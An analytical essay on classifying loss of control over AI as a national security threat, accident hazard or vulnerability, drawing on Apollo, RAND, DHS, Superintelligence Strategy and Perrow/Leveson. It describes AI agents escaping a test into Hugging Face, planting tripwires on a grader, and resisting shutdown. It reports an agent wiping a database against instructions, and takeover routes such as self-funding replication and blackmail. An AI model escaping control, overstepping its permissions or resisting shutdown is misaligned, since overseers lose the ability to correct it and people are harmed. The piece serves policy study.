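# Loss of control over AI as a category of national security threat

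## What loss of control means and how security agencies classify dangers

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 noted that computer scientists have discussed the possibility since the early days of their field. Security officials took it up only recently. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, included AI systems that might evade human oversight in his annual update on threats. That year the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is.

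Governments have mostly classified mass-casualty dangers by who causes them, either hostile states or terrorists. An AI system that nobody effectively controls fits neither category well. Some strategists, legislators and intelligence chiefs therefore propose a third class of threat. Others would group the problem with industrial accidents, and still others see no need for a separate category. They disagree partly about AI itself and partly about terms. AI researchers have not settled what loss of control means, and security analysts give "threat", "hazard" and "vulnerability" distinct technical meanings that people often blur in everyday speech.

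### Four definitions and a deleted database

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. Researchers disagree on how capable an AI system has to be before people can lose control of it, whether people lose control itself or only oversight, and whether they can regain it. Four of the definitions matter most for policy.

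The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments for developers under the EU AI Act, describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition does not require the loss to be permanent or the damage to be large. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes this definition and the Code's list of possible causes, which includes misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims that conflict with what people intended), deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in its goals, and AI systems that create or improve other AI systems.

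The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review commissioned by the countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, uses a much stricter definition. AI systems must "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic, whether or not anyone can recover control.

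Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines loss of control most broadly. Any one of seven conditions is enough: an AI system acts against its instructions or programming, breaks its operators' rules, alters its own safety constraints without authorisation, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues unintended goals, subverts oversight or shutdown, or "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

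These texts can classify the same incident differently. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as files, accounts or a browser. In 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit wiped an entire production database, the live data on which a business runs, despite explicit instructions to make no changes. Under the bill this is loss of control, since the agent acted against its instructions and the first alternative requires nothing more. The phrase about harm to humanity appears only in the seventh alternative, though a court might try to apply it to the other six. Under the International AI Safety Report it is not loss of control, because people regained control without difficulty. RAND's definition probably excludes it too, because although oversight failed, the loss of one database is far from a catastrophe.

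The EU Code is the hard case because, read literally, it covers the incident, in which the users could not reliably direct the system. Stix and colleagues concede this but argue against the literal reading. Their reasons are that the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and that the concrete scenarios in the research literature all involve far greater damage. The argument from the Code's text is stronger, because researchers' choice of scenarios is weak evidence of what the Code's drafters meant.

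The differences between these definitions matter in practice. An agency using the bill's wording would have to log every disobedient software agent, and officials would soon stop reading the log. But if the agency waited to open a case until there was no clear path to regaining control, it could do little about it.

The phrase "loss of control" also has older meanings in government. In US defence documents it can refer to an adversary gaining control of a nuclear weapon, in aviation to an aircraft departing from its flight path, and in nuclear regulation to either a runaway chain reaction or the loss of a licensed radioactive source. Stix and colleagues searched these industries for a definition they could borrow, but found none that accounted for a system that might itself cause the loss of control.

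### Active and passive loss of control

The International AI Safety Report, as summarised by the House of Lords Library, distinguishes two routes to loss of control. In active loss of control, the AI system itself undermines human control. Someone may have designed it to be hard to control, either to harm others or to protect the system from interference. It can also happen unintentionally through misalignment, when a system pursues the objective its developers set in a way they did not foresee, and in some cases evades oversight to continue. One form of evasion is "sandbagging", in which a system conceals what it can do by underperforming on tests.

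In passive loss of control, people stop exercising real oversight. The system's decisions may be too fast, complex or opaque for anyone to check. People may trust its output when other evidence should make them doubt it, a tendency known as automation bias. Competition can also push organisations to automate more than they can supervise.

Active loss of control presents security agencies with something that at least resembles an opponent, while passive loss of control has no opponent and often no specific date. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because it may be difficult to say when control was lost.

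People also disagree about whether losing control is itself a harm. Barrett and colleagues report one view that it is a psychological harm in itself, which people should prevent whatever else follows. The more common view is that it is a hazardous state, which may lead to harm. An airliner flying straight and level with nobody able to reach the controls has hurt no one yet, but its passengers are in danger. Engineers who analyse complex systems add that such a state can arise even when every component, including the AI, works as its makers intended. The hazardous-state view suits government better because agencies base their disaster planning on consequences.

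### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues proposed degrees of loss of control along two axes, severity and persistence, rather than choosing among the definitions. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and stopping whatever it has already set in motion. Engineers might manage the first but not the second if, for example, they shut a system down within an hour but it had already started an epidemic.

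The lowest degree is deviation, meaning events that cause some harm or inconvenience but that people can contain easily and cheaply. Examples include the deleted database and an incident in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Stix and colleagues illustrate it with a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports until people take the systems offline. Strict loss of control is maximal and permanent, and the standard example is human extinction. Stix and colleagues count only the bounded and strict degrees as loss of control proper.

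They reached these degrees by reading 130 works, where they found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or consensus definitions. They kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Eight of these were bounded and four were strict. None was as mild as a deviation, so they infer that researchers do not use "loss of control" for such small events.

That inference is shaky, because people mostly write scenarios to warn of disasters, so a shortage of small ones is no surprise. The graph's two axes are also not independent. Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both axes, and every scenario lies along the diagonal. The graph cannot show an event that is terrible but brief, or one that does little damage in any given month but is nearly impossible to reverse. Passive loss of control could easily be of the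 second kind, and they left the gradual disempowerment of humanity out of their study because of its uncertain nature. They do say that none of the boundaries is exact. The degrees are still useful as a rough vocabulary, mainly because they distinguish a wiped database from the end of humanity.

### Threat, hazard and vulnerability

Security analysts instead start by asking where the harm comes from. They define a threat as an actor with both the intent and the capability to do harm. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) lexicon defines an adversary as an "individual, group, organization, or government" that carries out harmful activities or intends to (DHS, 2010). An adversary that intends harm but lacks the capability is therefore not a threat.

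A hazard, such as an earthquake or badly stored chemicals, can cause harm without anyone intending it. DHS defines an accidental hazard as a source of harm created by "negligence, error, or unintended failure". A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat or hazard cause harm, such as an unpatched server, a levee in poor repair or a control room with too few staff at night. Official usage does not always separate hazards from intent; the DHS lexicon also has an entry for "intentional hazard".

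The DHS lexicon also uses the term "adaptive risk" for dangers where the people responsible can change their behaviour in response to defences. This covers terrorists who study checkpoints, but not natural hazards such as floods. An AI system that found ways around its safeguards would also be adapting to defences, but DHS reserves the term for threats that humans cause intentionally.

Analysts often combine the concepts in a formula, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sets out:

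Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat can in turn be split into intent × capability. In an example from the DHS lexicon, guards fail to stop an attack 10% of the time, and when they fail, the security equipment fails 30% of the time. An attempted attack therefore has a 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, chance of success, which is one way to measure vulnerability. If the chance of an attempt in a given year is 20% and a successful attack would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.03 × $1 billion, or $6 million a year. Halving the threat, the vulnerability or the consequences halves the risk, so a government can discourage attackers, strengthen the defences or limit the damage.

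Because the formula multiplies its terms, zero intent means zero threat and therefore zero risk, however many people might die. On a strict reading, it would assign no risk to the danger McCallum described in his 2025 speech, when he said that AI may never "mean" us harm but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it.

In practice, analysts do not apply the formula only to threats that involve intent. The Federation of American Scientists applies it to polio, where "threat" means widespread transmission of the virus. The Federation also warns that the formula is a heuristic and not a literal equation, because attackers adapt, weaknesses shift as defences change, and the three factors do not vary independently. The formula therefore does not rule out an AI system as a source of threat, but analysts have to decide whether they are using "threat" in a sense that requires intent,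 as with a terrorist, or in the looser sense that includes a virus.

### What counts as a national-level event

American officials can compare dangers without considering intent. DHS's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011) bases risk on how often an event is likely to happen and what it would do, which applies to both hurricanes and bombs. Officials sorted "national-level events" into three groups: natural hazards, technological or accidental hazards, and adversarial, human-caused dangers. For many of these events, DHS set a minimum level of harm that an event had to reach to count.

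| Event | Group | Minimum for a national-level event |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire | Natural | Direct economic losses above $100 million |
| Dam failure | Accidental | One death |
| Accidental food contamination | Accidental | 100 people in hospital and a multi-state response |
| Reactor core damage that releases radiation | Accidental | None |
| Cyberattack with physical effects | Adversarial | One death or losses of $100 million |
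| Cyberattack on data | Adversarial | Losses of $1 billion |
| Nuclear terrorism | Adversarial | None |

Some events have no minimum because their psychological effect could make them national emergencies even with few casualties and small losses.

The $1 billion figure links Apollo's degrees to the security agencies' categories. Stix and colleagues adjusted it for inflation, to about $1.4 billion, and used it as the line between deviation and bounded loss of control. This choice has odd results because the figure is the highest economic threshold in the assessment. If an AI system blacked out a city, killing several people and causing $300 million in losses, the event would be a deviation on Apollo's scale. If a hacker caused the same blackout, it would qualify as a national-level event on either deaths or economic losses. A single dollar scale also has to convert deaths into dollars and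 merge different kinds of harm into one score, both of which DHS refused to do.

The list dates from 2011 and has no entry for AI. It might still cover active loss of control, because the two cyberattack entries name no perpetrator, while every other entry in the adversarial group specifies a hostile non-state actor. An AI system that broke into networks without being told to could therefore arguably fall under the cyberattack entries. Passive loss of control does not fit the list, because DHS counted only events with a distinct beginning and end. It excluded slow political, economic and social trends, although it recommended including trends in later editions.

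The method has a limit that affects both kinds. DHS acknowledged that where its estimates relied on historical data, they might miss rare, extreme events, especially technological accidents. There is no historical data on loss of control over AI on a national scale.

### One system, three labels

The coding agent that wiped the database can be classified in more than one way. Most analysts would probably call it a hazard, since the software failed in a way nobody intended. A security auditor might instead point to a vulnerability, because someone had given the agent permission to delete live data and an intruder could have abused that permission. Calling the agent a threat would mean attributing an aim of its own to it, which seems implausible for a tool that botched a task. It would seem more plausible for a system that concealed its actions and resisted shutdown.

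A single chain of events can also fit first one label and then another. The Federation of American Scientists observes that if AI remains a powerful but ordinary technology, humans are still the main source of threat. If AI systems become much more autonomous, weak oversight would be a vulnerability that could let a system escape control and become a threat itself, something like an adversary.

Whether a danger is classified as a threat, a hazard or a vulnerability largely determines which institutions deal with it. Intelligence services assess a threat's intent and capability, while soldiers and diplomats try to deter it. DHS describes a deterrent as something that works by "instilling fear, doubt, or anxiety", and it is unclear what would do that to software. Safety regulators, engineers and emergency managers deal with hazards through testing, inspection and plans for when things fail.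 Responsibility for a vulnerability falls first to whoever runs the system, who can narrow its permissions, monitor it and keep a working off switch. These categories leave open which institution should be in charge when an AI system is doing serious damage that nobody intended and nobody can stop.

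## The case for a third class of threat beside states and terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) names three threats to national security: rival states, rogue actors (terrorist groups and small pariah states) and uncontrolled AI systems. It defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, when the paper came out Dan Hendrycks was the centre's director, Alexandr Wang was chief executive of the AI company Scale AI, and Eric Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google.

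Two of the three threats that Hendrycks and colleagues identify are old ones that AI makes worse. A state might use AI to develop a weapon that overturns the nuclear balance, and a terrorist group might use it to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. In both cases, people choose the target and use AI as a tool. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that losing control of an AI system is different because it opens new paths to mass destruction. They concede that this threat is the least understood of the three, but include it because it could permanently undermine national security.

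They do not say outright that an AI system can have intent, which the strict definition of a threat requires. They come closest when they claim that AI systems acquire coherent values during training, including preferences that nobody programmed.

### Three routes to losing control

Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways people could lose control of AI. The most gradual is dependence on automation, in which companies and armed forces hand AI systems one decision after another until switching them off would be too disruptive.

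A single person could also cause a loss of control by releasing a capable AI agent without safeguards. Someone has already tried something like this with ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to cause harm, but it achieved nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a far more capable agent instructed to "survive and spread". It could steal money online, where North Korea has stolen billions of dollars, and use it to run copies of itself in scattered data centres. It could also break into cameras and private messages and blackmail people who stood in its way. In their most extreme scenario, the agent takes over humanoid robots, uses them to spread several bioweapons at once, and then rebuilds the world's infrastructure under its own control.

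Some of these steps are more plausible than others. Human criminals already steal cryptocurrency and rent servers under false names, but the robots that the extreme version needs are still rudimentary, as Hendrycks and colleagues admit. The case for a third class does not depend on the robots, because an agent that can pay for its own computing no longer needs the person who released it, and that alone would change the problem for the police.

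Hendrycks and colleagues consider automated AI research the most formidable route to loss of control. They call it an "intelligence recursion", in which a population of AI systems designs the next generation without human work. The idea is old. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines with human abilities would soon outstrip people, and the mathematician I. J. Good later described a machine that redesigns itself in ever faster cycles.

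Their example starts with one AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. Its developer then makes 10,000 copies:

10,000 copies × 100 times human speed = the work of 1,000,000 human researchers

RAND's Mitre (2025) used the same number to convey the scale of the change in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asking a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company's next model could supply the equivalent of one million elite programmers.

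A million researchers would not make progress a million times faster, because experiments need computer time, some results have to wait for others, and copies of one system probably share the same blind spots. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suppose that research speeds up only tenfold overall, which would still fit a decade of AI development into one year. At that rate, AI would advance by two and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace while a safety team spent three months testing a new model, and by twenty years' worth while a law took two years to pass.

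How cautious the tenfold figure is depends on how a million compares with the number of human researchers already at work. If there were 10,000 of them, a million would be a hundredfold increase in labour, and a tenfold speed-up would mean that progress grows with the square root of labour (√100 = 10). That may be about right, or too optimistic if computer time is the limit. Hendrycks and colleagues offer the tenfold figure as an illustration and do not derive it.

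Hendrycks and colleagues give several reasons why control would fail during such a recursion. Today's safeguards are only moderately reliable, and they would have to hold from the first step. Developers could not rehearse the later stages without risking the disaster they wanted to avoid. People could review each step, but that would slow the research to human speed, and a developer racing rivals would be tempted to skip the reviews. They conclude that if people start a recursion at full throttle, losing control is "highly likely and the default".

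This conclusion is a judgement rather than a calculation. The arithmetic supports the claim that people would struggle to keep up, but showing that the resulting systems would act against people requires a separate argument that misalignment would persist or grow from one generation to the next. The conclusion also assumes that a developer would proceed at full speed, though it could choose to go slower.

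### The argument for a separate class

Hendrycks and colleagues never set out formally why uncontrolled AI deserves a class of its own. Their reasoning seems to run roughly as follows:

1. A danger deserves its own class if it has its own source and resists the tools that governments use against other dangers.
2. Governments can deter rival states, which have territory, wealth and leaders to lose.
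3. Terrorists are harder to deter, but governments can arrest them and deny them dangerous materials.
4. An uncontrolled AI system would be a source of harm in itself, because no state or group would be directing it.
5. Such a system may leave governments with nobody to deter or arrest.
6. The harm may be irreversible, so governments cannot rely on learning from a first failure.

The contrast between states and terrorists comes from the paper's strategy, which divides threat into intent and capability. Hendrycks and colleagues want to restrain the intent of rival states by threatening them. Because rogue actors are less predictable, they want to limit those actors' capability by keeping advanced chips and models from them.

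The possibility that loss of control would be irreversible is a reason to act early, but it is a weak argument for a separate class of threat. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also do permanent damage, and nobody reclassifies either for that reason. The case for a separate class therefore depends on the claims that the AI system is itself the source of harm and that governments would have nobody to deter or arrest.

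A threat belongs in a third class only if no person is responsible for it or if finding that person would not stop the harm. Difficulty in finding the person is not enough. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a case in which 17,000 human operators controlled about 1.5 million AI agents, an average of nearly ninety each, and warns that authorship and accountability become much harder to trace when so few people act through so many machines. But each of those agents still had an operator, so investigators in such a case face a hard search for a real person, as they often do with hackers.

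### Earlier and later advocates

The US State Department received a related warning a year before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. In late 2022 it had commissioned a study from Gladstone AI, a four-person firm according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) presented the resulting action plan after thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people in government, industry and research. Mark Beall told VentureBeat that he had previously headed AI policy at the Department of Defense. The plan carries a disclaimer that its views are not those of the State Department or the US government.

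The plan by Harris and colleagues identified two catastrophic risks to national security, weaponization and loss of control. Weaponization covers misuse by anyone, including states and terrorist groups, so the plan in effect separates the two risks by whether people direct the harm. It defines loss of control narrowly, as a future AI system becoming so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". Gradual dependence on automation would not qualify, nor would an escape that engineers contained.

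Harris and colleagues argued for a wide margin of safety because the risks were severe, uncertain and irreversible. They proposed export controls on the AI supply chain, a system of warning signs, contingency plans, a licensing agency and emergency powers. They measured the margin by "breakout time", the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch that equals the best one available. Their example regime aimed to keep that time at 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

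The plan by Harris and colleagues shows that a government can treat loss of control as a national security matter without casting AI as an adversary. In discussing legal liability, they write of "AI accidents and weaponization", which makes loss of control seem more like an industrial disaster than an attack.

The question reached a wider security audience in May 2025, when Kelly asked a Washington gathering whether AI systems might themselves become a national security threat (Kelly 2025, *National Security & Defense*). The event's hosts included RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Kelly answered with a test borrowed from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which treats systems as dangerous if they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. He also thought analysts had neglected the possibility that large groups of agents might behave in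 ways no single agent would, as ant colonies do. He acknowledged that some people at the event doubted the whole scenario.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise in which participants simulated the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council responding to a loss-of-control scenario. The head of MI5 raised the subject of loss of control in October 2025, and in November CNAS (2025) listed its potential alongside automated cyberattacks and biosecurity risks as a matter for national security experts. None of this amounts to endorsing a third class of threat, because an agency can put a danger on its agenda without deciding what kind of danger it is.

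Goldstein's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, divides the problem much as the Gladstone plan does. He separates malevolent people who use AI from AI models that deceive their developers and try to "go rogue". But he looks to AI companies for a remedy, arguing that they create the risk and only they can contain it.

In 2026 commentators began to argue from real incidents. After an OpenAI model broke into Australian government servers, Alpert wrote in *US v China* that AI systems could now cause hostile actions with no political decision behind them. Security agencies normally read an intrusion as evidence of what some government or group wants, so an intrusion that nobody ordered would mislead them.

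Ben Hayum of CNAS has developed the idea furthest. In November 2026 he warned of "sovereign agents" (Euronews, *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch*, 2026). These agents would obtain their own computing power, copy themselves across networks and resist shutdown, according to Digi24's Romanian account of his study, *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*. Hayum distinguishes them from the "persistent agents" that broke out of several companies' cybersecurity tests that summer while working on a task.

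An agent could become sovereign because somebody told it to survive or gave it a task so long or difficult that it never ends. It could also conclude that staying in operation is the best way to complete its task. Hayum's example is Conway, a platform launched in February 2026. Its developers claimed to have built AI that could earn enough to support itself, replicate and evolve without human help. Hayum notes that agents had limited abilities at the time but have improved considerably since.

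### Overlap with states and terrorists

Two of the three routes to loss of control in *Superintelligence Strategy* begin with the kind of human actor governments already watch. A person who releases an AI agent to cause mass death is a terrorist with an unusual weapon. Automated AI research needs a company or a state to start it, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that states may do so to get ahead of their rivals. On this view, both dangers fit the existing classes.

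Loss of control over AI usually has a human cause, even when nobody meant any harm. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Leah Siskind, a former Department of Homeland Security official, pointed out in The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) that people had lowered the models' safety limits for the test, designed the enclosure, and given the agents a tool that could reach the internet. Each was a decision that others could have reviewed and prevented.

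Defenders of a third class can reply that an AI agent may keep doing harm after the authorities have stopped the person who launched it. Arresting the creator does not switch off an agent that pays for its own servers. This is true, but it does not justify a separate class, because an engineered pathogen also keeps spreading after the police catch the terrorist who released it. Hendrycks and colleagues stress this feature of biological weapons and still discuss them under terrorism.

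Unlike a virus, which can evolve to evade a vaccine but cannot plan, an escaped AI system could respond deliberately to the people trying to stop it. If one data centre cut it off, it could move to another, find new funding and mislead investigators. The argument for a third class of threat therefore holds only if the system can survive without the people who launched it and adapt to what its opponents do.

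The Hugging Face agents did not meet the first condition. The Hyperdimensional newsletter's *on the loose* notes that they did not copy their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or look for replacement computing power. Cutting the electricity would have stopped them, although there were quicker methods. The newsletter calls them rogue but not sovereign, and predicts that sovereign agents will exist "sooner or later". For now, the reply mostly describes a class of threat that governments may face in future.

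The reply works best for a released agent that manages to support itself. While systems doing automated research stay in known data centres, the company or state that owns the buildings can shut them down, and other governments can press it to do so. If copies get out, governments face the same problem as with a released agent. The reply fails for dependence on automation, where there is no culprit and the systems need not resist anyone, since they keep running because people want them to. The argument therefore supports a narrower class than the one Hendrycks and colleagues propose, limited to AI systems that can sustain themselves and work around efforts to stop them.

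Siskind's point still matters for preventing this narrower class of threat, because governments can hold developers accountable for the decisions that let a system escape. Once a system has escaped, assigning blame does little to help the people who have to deal with it.

### Which tools would still work

The argument also holds that uncontrolled AI resists the tools that work on states and terrorists. This is probably right for deterrence, though not by definition. A threat works if its target learns of it, believes it and has something to lose, and an AI system that needs to keep running to reach its goal has something to lose. The Hugging Face incident gives some reason to doubt that deterrence would work. According to War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, some agents planted hidden tripwires to observe a presumed grader, knowing that this could end their runs. One of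 them reasoned that its utility might already be close to zero and that sacrifice was rational. The article cautions against reading loyalty or fear of death into this. Even so, a threat of shutdown would have had little effect on such an agent. Threats of death likewise have little effect on suicide bombers, but governments have never treated them as a separate class of threat.

Governments rely on denial against attackers they cannot deter, and denial would work to some extent against an AI system. An escaped agent needs chips, electricity and money. The chip tracking that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend against terrorists could also make it harder for an agent to find hardware. They also propose that every AI agent carry an identifier linking it to a legal entity with human backing, and that other agents refuse to trade with any agent that lacks one. Someone planning to release a dangerous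 agent would not register it, but the agent might then struggle to buy what it needed.

Hayum's recommendations rely on similar methods. Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, a Serbian report on his study, mentions stronger protection for identity checks and payment systems, limits on releasing models that anyone can download, and liability for people who build or launch sovereign agents. Liability influences people before an agent escapes, while payment controls could still hamper the agent afterwards. Hayum doubts that such measures will always be enough. He warns that if agents built a hidden and decentralised infrastructure, there might be no way left to stop them, and he urges the United States to prepare for prevention to fail.

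*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness, but none of the three is specific to loss of control, its third threat. Competitiveness is mostly about economic and military strength. Deterrence would curb some loss-of-control scenarios, but only by threatening the states whose projects might cause them. The measures aimed at the AI systems themselves appear in the chapter on nonproliferation. Developers would limit the systems' hacking abilities, cut them off from outside networks and monitor them for deception.

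Hendrycks and colleagues compare these measures to double-walled tanks in chemical plants and control rods in nuclear reactors. They also cite Bhopal and Chernobyl, disasters they say better safeguards could have helped prevent. All of these examples come from accident prevention. If a danger belongs in a separate class only when it needs its own tools, the paper has not yet made the case for uncontrolled AI. A defender could answer that the tools do not exist yet, and that governments will build them only once an agency is responsible for the danger. That is a fair argument for making an agency responsible, but it could just as well be a safety regulator.

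## The case for treating it as an accident hazard

People who regard loss of control as an accident hazard see it as a failure of a complex system and would make a safety regulator responsible for it. They think governments can manage it much as they manage nuclear plants and aircraft, without assuming an adversary. Nuclear regulators license a plant before it runs and require backup cooling. Air accident investigators publish the causes of crashes so that other airlines can fix the same fault.

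Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made this case to the armed forces in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He expected complex, opaque and interacting technologies to produce accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", meaning behaviour that nobody designed. He concluded that the American national security establishment would sometimes lose control of what it had created. Military superiority would not prevent this, because rivals soon acquire new technologies and often run them with lower safety standards. Nor would deterrence, since it "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". Danzig therefore wanted the military to shift some of its effort from preparing for attacks to preparing for accidents.

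Danzig went further in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018): "Error is as important as malevolence." The article's examples include the largest American nuclear test, at Bikini Atoll, which exceeded its estimated yield and exposed more than 600 people to radiation with no enemy involved. But he also wrote that nobody can reliably estimate the risks of losing control. Experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computers gives good reason to expect accidents, but it cannot show that error is as dangerous as malevolence.

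Pentagon officials had promised that a human would always have the final say over lethal force. Danzig thought this safeguard was of little and declining benefit. Commanders now see most of a battle through screens, and if the same computers collect the data, interpret it and recommend an action, the person who approves the action is not an independent check. Breaking Defense gives the example of a cybersecurity AI that wrongly attributes a North Korean attack on the US power grid to Russia, so that a human has to decide whether to retaliate against the wrong country.

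### Why complex systems fail

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the best-known theory behind the accident view in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that two properties make a system prone to disaster. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, where the system has so little slack that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. A factory that receives parts hourly, for example, has to stop when a delivery is late. Perrow thought that systems with both properties would eventually have accidents that nobody could foresee or prevent. He called these accidents "normal" because he considered them inevitable, even if rare.

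Other scholars answered that some organisations, such as the crews of aircraft carriers, run dangerous technology for years with few accidents because of training, redundancy and a habit of reporting mistakes. *Machine Failing* (2024) applies this debate to military software and traces part of the danger to the way armed forces acquire and develop it. It warns that an accident at sea, where navies rely on navigation software, could be one of the most likely triggers of a conflict between the United States and China. The debate affects policy because good management may be enough if Perrow's critics are right, but if he is right, AI should not be installed in some places at all.

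Perrow's theory suits sudden failures better than passive loss of control. He left out harms that build up gradually while the machinery works as intended, such as pollution from fossil fuels. Growing dependence on AI resembles those harms more than a reactor meltdown.

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed an account that covers both. She treats safety as a control problem. A system is safe while it stays within certain limits, and an accident happens when the people or devices that should keep it there fail. Her method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, map who controls what, ask how each control action could become unsafe, and look for the causes. Barrett and colleagues adapted the method to AI.

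### A control loop for fuel supplies

Suppose an army lets an AI agent decide which convoys take fuel to which units. The loss to prevent is a unit being stranded in combat, and the hazard is a unit's fuel reserve falling below two days' supply without anyone noticing.

The controllers in this control loop are the logistics officers. Their control actions are to change the agent's priorities, cancel an order or switch the agent off. The controlled process is the agent together with the convoys and depots. Feedback comes from a screen that shows how much fuel each unit has. The officers base their decisions on a mental picture of how all this works, which Leveson calls the process model.

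The developers told the agent to minimise shortages in the stock database. The database counts fuel as delivered as soon as someone assigns a convoy to carry it, so the agent clears shortages by assigning convoys, including some that cannot leave for days. A battalion starts with 60,000 litres and burns 20,000 a day. After two days it has 20,000 litres, enough for one more day, but the screen still shows 60,000. The shortage stays hidden even though the database follows its rules, the agent meets its target and the officers respond sensibly to what they see.

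STPA looks for four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

| Problem with the control action | Fuel example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is necessary | Officers leave the agent running because the screen shows no shortage |
| Someone takes it when it does harm | Officers cancel a detour because they do not know that a bridge is down |
| It comes at the wrong time | Officers switch the agent off after the convoys have left |
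| It lasts for the wrong length of time | Officers restart the agent before anyone has measured the tanks |

Barrett and colleagues suspect that errors of timing and duration will be especially hard to prevent, because AI systems can act much faster than people. If the agent reassigns convoys every ten minutes and the officers review its work once a day, it makes 144 rounds of decisions between reviews.

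Leveson warns against only correcting the database, the obvious repair, because the organisation that let one bad rule through will probably let through others. Controls also weaken over time, because people grow complacent when nothing has gone wrong and their understanding of the system goes out of date as it changes. Regular audits and a review of every change to the system can catch this.

The loop also accounts for passive loss of control. The officers might know they should switch the agent off but hesitate because nobody remembers how to plan convoys by hand. In STPA, this is a failure to take a necessary control action, and the analysis applies even if the agent resists no one.

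### Malfunctions that alignment would not prevent

The fuel agent was misaligned in a mundane way, since its target differed from what the officers wanted. Better alignment would remove that fault, but Stix and colleagues argue that AI systems would still have "pure malfunctions", in which a system stops working as intended for reasons unrelated to its aims. Their example comes from GPT-2 and GPT-3, early language models from OpenAI. When users asked about a certain rare string of letters, a model explained the word "distribute" instead.

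Engineers often discover such faults only when they occur. A developer could rule out loss of control in advance only by showing that no serious malfunction was possible during a system's working life, which Stix and colleagues consider extraordinarily difficult. Small risks also add up across systems. If 1,000 systems each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious malfunction in a year, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one malfunction that year would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

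The risk of accidents lasts longer when old systems stay in use. *AI Accidents*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that airlines and stock exchanges still rely on COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, and suggests that flawed machine learning models from 2020 could likewise remain in use for decades, even if later ones are safer.

All this makes malfunctions nearly certain, but not necessarily catastrophic. Stix and colleagues say that society would be in a "state of vulnerability" once an AI system had enough capability and access for a malfunction to cause loss of control. They argue that most paths from this state lead to disaster. Much of that conclusion follows from the definition, so the hard question is whether society will reach that state. A system that merely malfunctions also has no reason to hide or to resist being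 switched off. It could do terrible damage in an hour, but it is less likely than a misaligned system to keep doing it for months.

### Limiting use, access and permission

If malfunctions are inevitable, it makes sense to limit what they can affect. Stix and colleagues prefer this to limiting an AI system's capabilities, because researchers do not agree on which capabilities would allow loss of control or how much of each would be dangerous. They recommend three kinds of limit instead.

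The deployment context is where people use a system and what for. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that selects the army's targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and the setting is complex and leaves little time to respond. This test draws on Perrow. They count critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research as high-stakes, and they would forbid some uses outright, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

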